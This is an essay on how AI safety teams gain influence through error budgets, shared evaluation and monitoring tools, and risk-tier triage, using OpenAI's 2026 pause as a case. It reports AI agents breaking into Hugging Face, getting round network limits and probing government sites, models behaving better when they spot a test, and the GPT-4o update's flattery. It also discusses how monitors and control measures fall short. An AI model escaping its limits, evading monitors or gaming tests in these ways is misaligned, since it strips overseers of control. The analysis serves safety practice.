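Some risks never fall to zero, and product and reliability teams can argue about how much is acceptable. Engineers who keep large online services running, notably at Google, developed the error budget to settle this argument in advance. The two teams agree on how much failure to allow over a given period. The product team can release as it likes until that allowance runs out. After that, it can release only repairs until the service is reliable again.

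A service that aims to answer a fraction T of its N requests correctly has a budget of (1 − T)N failures. For example, a service with a 99.9% target and 10 million requests a month can fail 10,000 times. If a careless release causes 7,000 failures in an afternoon, the product team has only 3,000 left for the rest of the month, so it has its own reason to be careful.

An error budget is a gate that the product team accepts before anyone knows which release it will stop. Nobody then has to persuade an executive that a particular launch is dangerous, and reviewers don't have to defend a personal judgement. This avoids a lot of the resentment behind the "department of no". An error budget works only if executives let it stop a valuable launch. Someone outside the product team also has to count the failures, because a team can preserve its budget by not looking for them.

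AI developers could use error budgets for frequent, fairly minor problems, such as wrongly refusing harmless requests. Error budgets don't work for disasters such as engineered epidemics, because even one is unacceptable, and a budget of zero would halt releases only after the first one had happened.

### What a shorter queue is worth

In a made-up example, an AI company has 40 launches a year and each waits 15 days for a safety review, for a total of 600 days. The safety team then builds a standard set of tests that lets 32 of the launches pass in 3 days each, while the other 8 still wait 15.

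| Invented example | Launches | Days each | Total days waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before: full review for all | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| After: standard tests | 32 | 3 | 96 |
| After: full review | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| After: all launches | 40 | 5.4 on average | 216 |

The new system cuts waiting by 384 days, or 64%. It may cut more, because reviewers with 8 launches to read instead of 40 can start each one sooner. They could instead spend up to five times as long on each launch, which may be a better use of the time if those 8 are the dangerous ones.

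The calculation leaves out the work of building and updating the tests, which would take about 660 working days if three people spent a year on it. The company then breaks even in the first year only if a day's delay to a launch costs it at least as much as 1.7 days of an employee's time. Delaying a major product would easily cost that much, but delaying a small internal tool might not.

It also leaves out problems that the tests can't detect. Suppose two of the 32 quick launches have a fault that a person would have noticed in a full review. The company gains 192 days of earlier launches for each fault it lets through. That trade-off is good if the fault is an irritating tone of voice, but terrible if the model helps people break into hospitals. The time saved is visible on the first day, while the missed faults may take months to appear, so a safety team will tend to hear praise for its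 new system before it learns whether the system works. The team can learn sooner by giving a full review to a few quick launches chosen at random.

### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Kern's method requires someone to write down exactly what must never happen. For SQL injection, the rule is that text from a user must never reach the database as a command. No one can write an equally exact rule against encouraging a person's delusions, because the same reply may comfort one user and harm another. Security engineers also have decades of experience with the common kinds of flaw and know how to fix most of them, while AI safety teams are still discovering new kinds of failure and often have no reliable fix for the ones they know.

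Ordinary software can also be made safe piece by piece. If the library is safe and the rest of the code contains no risky operations, the finished program is free of that kind of flaw. With AI models, changes that look fine separately can go wrong together, as they did in the GPT-4o update. A safety team therefore has to test each finished model, and can't approve a training method once for everybody to reuse, as Google's experts can with a library.

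Tests are also a weaker tool than the ones Google relied on. Kern quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Google got round this by structuring programs so that automatic checks could rule out a flaw in every possible run. Nobody can yet do that for the behaviour of a large neural network. The automated checks on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, missed its worst behaviour. Unlike a database library, a model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

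Netflix's guardrails also relied on mistakes being repairable. Chan's team accepted that it couldn't prevent every problem, so it focused on finding problems quickly and fixing them in the live service. That approach works for a wrong permission or a faulty chatbot update, but not for publishing a model's weights.

The comparison works much better for the systems around a model. AI agents need permissions, network access and logs, just as Netflix's applications did, so a safety team can copy safe defaults for these almost directly from security practice. The research model that got online at OpenAI in September 2026 exploited a configuration error, the kind of mistake Security Monkey checked for. For the model's own behaviour, standard tests can catch known failures and leave reviewers more time to look for new ones. Netflix still needed people to find about a third of its worst security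 flaws. AI safety is a much younger field, so a safety team should probably plan for people to find a larger share.

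## Building safety tools that every AI team depends on

AI safety teams build five main kinds of tool for other teams to use. Evaluation software tests a model and records the results. Automated behaviour audits place a model in simulated situations and check for deception and other misconduct. Misuse classifiers scan users' conversations with a model and block the dangerous ones. Monitors check models' behaviour during training and everyday work for signs of trouble. Secure environments limit the damage a model can do while it runs.

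Product and research teams adopt these tools to save work or remove a reason for delay. In return, the safety team gets information and influence that it would otherwise have to ask for.

### Inspect, Petri and Anthropic's classifiers

Inspect is evaluation software that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released for anyone to use in May 2024. Researchers can use it to build multi-step tests, run them on several models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure environments for running AI agents. METR, another evaluator, built its testing platform on top of Inspect.

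Shared software also makes tests easier to check. If every team in a company logs its tests in the same way, a safety reviewer can see what a team did and repeat the test on the next model. AISI learns less than such a reviewer would, because outsiders can use Inspect without sending AISI their results.

Petri, the suite of behaviour tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, replaces a lot of manual work. Anthropic explains that to audit a model by hand, researchers often have to build an environment for it, run it, read the transcripts and combine the results. Petri uses one AI model as the auditor, which simulates the situations, and another to judge the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company also used it in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated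 AI model safety audits*.

The people training a new model get a quick comparison with earlier ones. The safety team gets similar measurements for each model, so it can notice if, say, deception has become more common since the last release. The team still has to read some transcripts, because the judge is a model and may be wrong.

Anthropic's misuse classifiers took longer to become practical. They screen for attempts to get dangerous help from Claude, for example with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. A revised version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more computing power and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. These drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system,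 according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor.

The successor runs a check that uses very little compute on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, which would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million instead of 38,000. Protection didn't suffer, since testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system and found only one high-risk weakness.

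A product manager could reasonably object to a filter that made a model almost a quarter more expensive to run, but would find it much harder to object to an increase of 1%. Anthropic's researchers removed most of the objection by making the filter cheaper to run, which probably did more for its adoption than another memo about the risk of chemical weapons would have.

### Four sources of leverage

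The people who build a shared tool choose its defaults. Teams that adopt Inspect also get its ways of logging results and isolating untrusted code, and a busy researcher has little reason to replace settings that work. The builders therefore influence projects they have never discussed.

A tool can also show the safety team what others are building. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who hasn't investigated depends on what the proposer tells her. Monitoring gives her another source of information. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring coding agents across its standard internal deployments and sending suspicious cases to human reviewers. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to the institute's own methods, describes a shared system that gives researchers convenient access to outside companies' models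 and lets the institute audit what they do and control the cost. With tools like these, the safety team can find out about a new project even if nobody remembers to mention it.

Tools also help a safety team persuade executives, because they can measure the problem the team is worried about. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite testers' unease, because the user data was favourable. A measured rise in flattery would have been harder to dismiss. Measurements also show executives the drawbacks of a protection, which can work against the safety team, as it did with the first classifiers, but at least the team then knows what to improve.

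A safety team has the most leverage when researchers can't run their jobs without its tools. Researchers can ignore advice and carry on working, but they have to use a monitor if their jobs won't start without it. OpenAI imposed conditions of this kind on much of its research in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's pause and migration

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped the research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, and staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

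In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Later that week, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

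OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, though other research and work on customer products continued.

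When the two weeks ended, many Astra jobs stayed paused because staff hadn't yet moved them to the new environments and brought them up to standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order makes sense, because someone has to study Astra before the company can tell whether other work on it is safe. It also gave researchers further back in the queue a good reason to help with the migration.

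OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce output.

eWeek described this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models, which overstates it. For every 100 units of computing that monitored models use to produce output, OpenAI spends another 20 on watching them, so monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. The overall cost depends on how much work the company monitors, and it hasn't disclosed that share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored output accounted for half of all its research computing, for example, the extra cost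 would be 10%. OpenAI told reporters that customers wouldn't pay for it.

OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitors. This was a real sacrifice, because AI researchers inside a company compete for computing power.

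OpenAI's leadership has the final say on safeguards, and Altman and other leaders publicly defended the slowdown, so the pause shouldn't be read as the safety team's victory over the executives. The leaders had strong reasons to act, including a notorious break-in and a published rule about Critical models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the measures weren't simply a reaction to Hugging Face. Still, the break-in must have made them easier to approve.

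The staff who built the new environments and monitors had a different kind of influence, because they supplied what was needed to end the pause. Without their work, executives would have had to run Astra in the old environments or not at all. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that when OpenAI stopped training again in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The people who can build those safeguards have a large say in when OpenAI becomes confident enough to resume. A safety team that can't build them has to ask for an open-ended pause, which executives are less likely to accept.

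Outsiders disagreed about whether the pause was needed. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, and published a 186-page risk report to support this. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that OpenAI's pause was a positive sign and that a developer should get as much time as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. By that test, the continued hold on unmigrated jobs matters more than the two-week delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to partly determine whether it lasted.

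### Is a compulsory tool still enabling?

A compulsory tool is a gate if somebody has to approve each job before it can run. OpenAI was operating a gate in this sense in July, when staff judged jobs one by one and researchers couldn't be sure which would pass. Once a company has written down its requirements and the new environments are ready, researchers should be able to meet the requirements without asking for permission, so the tool would still be compulsory but would no longer be a gate.

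OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for halting research jobs that the company described in November, falls between gatekeeping and enabling. Jobs connect to it without a separate review, but staff can stop any of them later, a compromise similar to the one in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Even an automatic requirement can become a gate again if people have to queue to meet it. A migration may take months, or a monitor may keep stopping harmless jobs until a specialist reviews them. Whoever manages the queue then decides whose research happens first, and a long enough wait can end a project that no one rejected.

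Making a tool compulsory also deprives its builders of useful criticism. Jason Chan's team at Netflix found out quickly if it had built a bad tool because engineers could stop using it, whereas OpenAI's researchers can't abandon a required monitor. A safety team that makes its tool compulsory should therefore publish how often the tool raises false alarms and how long it delays people, and promise to fix it when those figures get too high. Otherwise other teams will see the safety team as an obstacle, and it will still have all the work of maintaining software.

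Still, the same tool can both restrict people and enable them. When OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from internal use in July 2026, staff lost a useful assistant. OpenAI then built a monitor for the model and replayed situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and staff regained limited access. They had to accept the monitor, but without it they might have had no access at all.

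### The dispute over speeding up AI

Safety tools that help a company resume training or release a model sooner may also speed up the development of dangerous AI. People have argued about this for years, mostly over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula, since a system that pursues a badly written goal may do harm. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make language models follow instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable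 numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used similar training, and its success drew enormous investment into AI.

Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped turn an awkward technology into a popular product, and so hastened the dangers they feared. In a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that holding it back might have slowed AI for a while, but people would have underestimated what models could do and then faced a more sudden change. He also saw RLHF as a necessary step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge, though he didn't think every improvement in RLHF counted as progress on safety.

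We can only guess how much difference RLHF made, because nobody can rerun the past decade without it. The critics are right that it made models more useful, since the comparison with GPT-3 is hard to explain otherwise, whatever imitation might have achieved. Its safety record is mixed. RLHF helped teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but rewarding answers that users liked also contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

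The argument has since moved from training methods to pauses. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls, reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. On that reasoning, tools that help a careful company keep pace with competitors are valuable even when they speed up its development. But if Anthropic is wrong about its competitors or its own carefulness, the same tools remove one of the few reasons to slow down.

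Safety teams can at least sort tools by what they improve. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons may allow an earlier launch, but it doesn't make the model more capable. A better way of training a model to do what people want may make it both safer and more capable, so a safety team should think harder before sharing one. Evaluation software is somewhere in between, because research teams can use the results to decide what to improve next.

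### Measuring ability instead of safety

A related weakness of evaluation software is that its scores may reflect a model's ability more than its safety. AISI describes Inspect as a toolkit for evaluating capabilities, and many of its ready-made tests cover coding, reasoning and knowledge. Any team trying to build a stronger model would want those results. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many supposed safety tests rose with general ability. A company could then train a bigger model and report the higher scores as progress on safety.

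A safety team still has to measure ability. It needs to know whether a model can break into networks before it can choose suitable protections, and a high score on that test is a warning. But it is a mistake to present a test of general ability as a test of good conduct. A team can check for this by running its test on models of very different ability. If the strongest model always comes out safest, the test probably adds little to what ability tests already measure.

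Petri is more useful on this point because it scores how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives someone, so a very capable model can still score badly.

### False comfort

People may take more risks when they think a tool is protecting them. This is dangerous if, for example, a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic has tried to make Petri's tests harder to recognise. *Petri 2.0* (2026) combined such changes with 70 new scenarios, and the third version can test a model with the same instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. These changes should help, but a clean result is still weaker evidence if the model can spot the test.

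The best way to address this worry is to plant a known problem and see whether the tool finds it. In an experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers tried their audits on models trained to sabotage the company and concluded that the audits could catch an overt saboteur. This is reassuring about blatant misconduct, but a model that sabotaged its work rarely and carefully would be a much harder test.

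Even accurate detection can give false comfort if nobody acts on it in time. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of an agent getting round its network limits. Human reviewers began looking into it three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the training job, according to the Chinese television report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). If this alert was in OpenAI's most serious class, staff had 30 minutes to clear it or pause the work, and they missed that limit by about two hours.

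Control Room's 35-second limit starts only when somebody decides to intervene, so it would help much only if staff had spent most of the two and a half hours trying to shut the job down, rather than deciding whether to. A safety team should therefore time the whole response, from the first sign of trouble to the moment the model stops, and rehearse it before a real incident.

A safety tool also can't find problems where nobody has installed it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitors covered the work it considered riskiest but not all the training and testing in which models used tools.

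### Becoming a help desk

A popular tool creates a lot of work for the people who built it. For example, if ten safety staff have 50 working days a week between them, and each team that uses their software needs one day of help a week, supporting 20 teams takes 40% of their time and supporting 50 takes all of it. The safety team may then look more influential than ever, but it has no time to look for new dangers because it is busy fixing other teams' installations.

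A safety team can reduce the burden of maintaining its tools by sharing the work. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and AISI published its Playbook partly so that other organisations wouldn't have to work everything out from scratch. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral, but the move also lets another organisation maintain the software.

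However, giving a tool away can reduce a safety team's influence. Hickson and colleagues theorized that a department loses power when others can easily do its job, and anyone can now run Petri without asking Anthropic's safety staff. Those staff keep an advantage only if they are better than others at inventing new tests and interpreting the results. This is another reason to protect time for research, perhaps by capping the hours spent on support or asking each large user to lend an engineer.

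The team shouldn't try to eliminate support work, because support requests help it learn what product teams are building. For example, the safety team may first hear about an agent that can move money between bank accounts when a product team asks how to test it.

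## Sorting launches by risk

A safety team with popular tools will hear about more launches than it can examine, so it needs to triage them by risk. Reviewers can then study the most dangerous launches closely while the rest go out quickly.

### From questionnaire to tier

Triage starts with a short form that the product team fills in as soon as it has a plan. The form should ask for facts. If it asks whether a feature is "high-risk", a product manager has to guess what a reviewer would think, and has a reason to guess low. An AI company could ask:

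- Does the launch use a new model, or give an existing model new tools, data or permissions?
- Can it spend money, send messages or delete files without a person approving each action?
- Does it remove or loosen a filter, monitor or other protection?
- Will children use it, or people who want advice about their health or legal position?
- How many people will have it in the first week?
- Could the company withdraw it completely within a day?

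The answers put the launch in a risk tier, and each tier has a rule for what must happen before release. Here is a simple scheme with invented time limits:

| Tier | Example | What must happen before release | Time limit | If reviewers run out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast lane | A new menu in a chat app | The launch passes automatic tests | Same day | The launch goes ahead |
| Standard review | A chatbot that can search a user's email | One reviewer reads the test results and can demand changes | 5 working days | The reviewer's manager decides the next day |
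| Full review | A new frontier model, or an agent that makes payments | Reviewers run their own tests and a named executive decides | 15 working days | The launch waits |

The safety team should write the questions and the rules, and software can then assign the tier. A product team may move its launch up a tier, but only the safety team should be able to move one down. If no rule fits, the launch should go to the higher tier until a person reviews it. That person should answer within a day or so, because the product team can't plan its schedule until it knows the tier.

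A tier can also become wrong after the software assigns it. The launch should move to a higher tier automatically if an answer on the form changes, a test gives a surprising result, far more people use the product than the team expected, or a protection that justified the low rating fails.

### What 1,000 days of review can find

Suppose an AI company has 500 launches a year, 10 of them dangerous, and its reviewers have 1,000 working days between them. Spending five days on every launch would take 2,500 days. If the reviewers instead picked 200 launches at random and spent five days on each, they would review about 4 of the 10 dangerous ones.

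A questionnaire that flags 90% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the others does much better. It sends 9 dangerous launches and 49 harmless ones to review. The reviewers can spend 15 days on each and still have time to audit 22 randomly chosen launches from the fast lane.

| Route | Launches | Dangerous launches | Days each | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review | 58 | 9 | 15 | 870 |
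| Fast lane, audited | 22 | 0.05 on average | 5 | 110 |
| Fast lane, not audited | 420 | 0.95 on average | 0 | 0 |
| All launches | 500 | 10 | | 980 |

One dangerous launch remains among the 442 in the fast lane, and the audit has a 5% chance of including it. If one ended up there every year, the team would have to repeat the audit for almost 14 years to have an even chance of catching at least one. For an even chance in a single year, it would have to audit 221 launches, which would take 1,105 days, more than the reviewers have for all their work.

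A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the fast lane is safe. Even if the fast lane contained ten dangerous launches instead of one, an audit of 22 launches would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

Random audits are much better at finding common mistakes than rare dangerous launches. If a fifth of product teams misunderstand one of the questions, a sample of 22 forms is about 99% certain to include at least one wrong answer. Checking a form may take only an hour or two, so the team can check a bigger sample. It makes sense to use random audits mainly to test whether the answers are true, and to look for rare dangerous launches in other ways.

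One way is to audit the launches that came closest to being flagged. If 44 such launches have an even chance of including the dangerous one, auditing half of them takes the same 110 days of work and gives a 25% chance of catching it. Another way is to check every fast-lane launch briefly. The 130 days left after the full reviews would allow more than two hours for each, and if a check that short spots the danger one time in four, it works equally well. Software can reduce the work these checks take. For example, OpenAI's newer monitoring system uses simple detectors to check every fragment of text a model produces, and automated investigators that use more computing power examine only what looks suspicious.

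The team can also test the questionnaire directly on past launches that turned out to be dangerous. Someone fills in the form for each launch using only what the product team knew at the time, and the team counts how many the questionnaire flags. Fifty cases would show whether it flags closer to 90% or 60% of dangerous launches. A young company won't have fifty, so it would have to add invented cases and other companies' accidents.

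A more cautious questionnaire isn't always better, because it leaves less time for each review. One that flagged all 10 dangerous launches and 30% of the others would send 157 to review, leaving about six days for each. If a 15-day review finds the problem 90% of the time, a six-day review would have to find it 81% of the time to catch as many dangerous launches.

### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Since 2019, Microsoft has used a trigger that sends certain uses of AI to specialists. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* calls it "a simple way to surface cases that need extra scrutiny". Product teams and staff who work with customers both use it.

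Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives three grounds for review, all of which include foreseeable misuse. The system might affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first. It might cause significant physical or psychological injury. Or it might restrict human rights, for example if cameras in public places interfere with the right to assemble. A model with modest capabilities can therefore need a close review if a hospital plans to use it to rank patients.

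The specialists received more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, almost a quarter of the about 1,900 they have handled since 2019. Over 30% involved AI agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. A company that reviewed only its own product launches could easily miss these.

Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release that year. It recently changed the rules for sorting them. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product or feature, and software identifies the requirements that apply. Microsoft added quality checks on the results because these employees often aren't experts in AI risk.

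A questionnaire can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Microsoft tries to address this with an Emerging Technologies programme, started in 2025, that studies new abilities, such as operating a computer, before the company has a formal policy for them. Other uses are familiar enough for a fixed rule. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records that Microsoft keeps a list of "restricted uses" with set limits on development or deployment, so reviewers don't have to argue each case from scratch.

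Microsoft's figures show that a large company can run this kind of triage on thousands of products a year, but they don't measure how many dangerous products the questions missed, which is the most important number and the hardest to obtain.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta used to have people assess almost every significant change to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. A change couldn't reach billions of users until the assessors approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

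Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review. EMARKETER, a market research firm, cited a report in The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

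Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling IAPP, the privacy profession's association, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". By his account, people write the rules in advance, for example on how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags, or the rules don't cover, goes to a person.

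Critics doubted that product teams would recognise serious risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argued that reviewers need expertise from several disciplines and must understand who will use a product and whom it will affect. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work if people oversaw it.

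Sherman's defence is convincing for tasks like data deletion, where the right answer rarely changes and software won't skip a step. It is less convincing for child safety, because a feature can follow every written rule and still help an adult approach a child. Yet according to the documents, Meta was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and violent content, and IAPP reported that youth protection would be among the first areas to use the new process.

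In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that the company didn't say how many, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported number at more than 100. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that a more consistent, automated process had replaced many individual manual reviews.

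By March 2026 the new system was central to Meta's reviews. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) says the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI usually does the first pass, which includes filling in forms and scanning proposals and code for problems. Manual work is meant to be the fallback, and experts check the AI's accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases.

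Protti says the system finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but gives no error rates. Even a low rate would matter at Meta's scale. If the company automated 27,000 reviews a year and one in a thousand missed a serious fault, 27 faulty changes would reach the public. Meta's audits could show whether the software applies the rules correctly, but random audits would probably miss most of those 27 changes.

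The job cuts are also a concern. In the invented example, triage works well because reviewers spend the time they save on the 58 riskiest launches. A company that cuts reviewers as it automates loses some of that benefit, and Meta hasn't shown that its experts now spend longer on each difficult case.

### High and Critical as tiers

OpenAI sorts models instead of products. Its Preparedness Framework rates them by what they can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. These are OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity, slightly simplified:

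| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below High | Less than the abilities below | Nothing extra under the framework |
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws | Secure the model, add protections against misuse before public release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
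| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Have safeguards in place during development, and halt development until it has specified them |

Rating the model saves work, because every product built on it can start from the same rating. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards and need few new ones. But a model rated below High can still do harm in a sensitive use, such as managing a hospital's waiting list. A company therefore needs to assess how the model will be used, as Microsoft does, as well as the model itself, as OpenAI does.

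OpenAI also has a sensible policy of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. In August 2026, it tightened security around Astra when it only suspected the model had Critical hacking ability. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker rules. This caution means that some models will get expensive protections they don't need.

### The evaluations that OpenAI didn't monitor

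Before mid-2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". These workloads combined its most capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It didn't monitor all of its other work in which models used tools.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July began in that other work, during tests of models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the monitors weren't running on those tests. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so sorting by release plans wouldn't have caught it either.

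The lower priority made sense only while the evaluations stayed isolated. OpenAI had tested the environment in which they ran, and a model that can't reach anything seems less dangerous than one that works on the company's own systems. But the models were very capable, had reduced safeguards, and were attempting attacks.

OpenAI later checked how much the gap had mattered and concluded that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that monitoring could have prevented the worst of the incident. But OpenAI had improved the monitors it used in the investigation after learning what to look for, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

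Somebody also has to act on an alert, and people had already missed several chances. In late May, an internal team saw models getting forbidden internet access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how significant the models' earlier behaviour had been.

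The evaluations also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' models. When OpenAI later tested models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also blames faults in training and previously unknown flaws in the software meant to isolate the models.

The monitoring gap probably removed the best late chance to stop the models, though it didn't cause their behaviour. The May sighting showed that the isolation had failed, which should have been enough to move the evaluations to a higher tier. OpenAI has since replaced its judgement about which work is riskiest with a rule based on a model's ability and tool use, one of several changes it made around its August pause.

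### When teams choose their own tier

Product teams know their launches best, so they have to fill in the form, but they also want the faster review track. Even an honest team may describe its product optimistically, because it is thinking about how people should use the product rather than how they might misuse it.

If optimism lowered the share of dangerous launches that the invented company's questionnaire flags from 90% to 60%, four would go unflagged instead of one. A random audit of 22 launches would still miss all four about 82% of the time.

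Factual questions help because someone can check the answers. Software can compare a form with the agent's actual permissions, or fill in those answers before the product team sees the form. The safety team can also compare similar groups. If one agent-building group sends 2% of its launches to review and another sends 20%, someone should find out why. Microsoft's old security lifecycle went further and automatically failed any team that falsely claimed to be exempt.

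A company can also give teams less reason to understate risk in order to use the fast lane. When the choice is between one working day of review and 15, an optimistic answer saves a team nearly three weeks. With a five-day standard review, an honest answer delays the team less. Deliberate avoidance is harder to prevent, since a team that means to hide something may not fill in the form at all.

### Small changes that add up

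Exempting small updates keeps reviewers from spending most of their time on near-copies of models they have already approved. OpenAI's framework, for example, ordinarily requires no further safety measures when staff compress a model rated below High, train it a little more, or train a smaller model to imitate it. They need to reassess the result only if they have reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly.

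If a company compares each update only with the one before, small changes can add up to a large one that it never reviews. Suppose the company reviews an update only if it raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10%. Ten updates that each raise the score by 5% would raise it by 63% in total without triggering a review. If the company instead compared each update with the last version it had fully reviewed, the second update would trigger one.

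Permissions can build up in the same way. An assistant might first read a user's calendar, then read email, then send it, and finally pay bills. If the launch form lists only what is new, reviewers will see four minor changes. They need a list of everything the assistant can now do to see that a stranger might trick it into emptying a bank account. Reviewers should also test the finished product, because changes can interact, as they did in the GPT-4o update.

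People keep finding ways to get more out of the same model, so OpenAI's framework calls for occasional deeper studies to check the quick automated tests. A company could apply the same idea to every tier by making ratings expire after, say, six months. It would then review even unaltered products again after users had found new uses for them.

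## Proposing changes that cost growth: Facebook's integrity teams

Reviewing an already popular product can lead to awkward recommendations to change it so that people use it less. Facebook's integrity teams made many such recommendations between 2017 and 2021. They had excellent data and skilled engineers and could test ideas on millions of people, but they couldn't order or stop a change.

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's integrity teams comes from the reporter Jeff Horwitz and from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed in 2021. People write more memos about a rejected proposal than about one accepted without dispute, so these sources probably make the teams look less successful than they were.

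### How a proposal reached a decision

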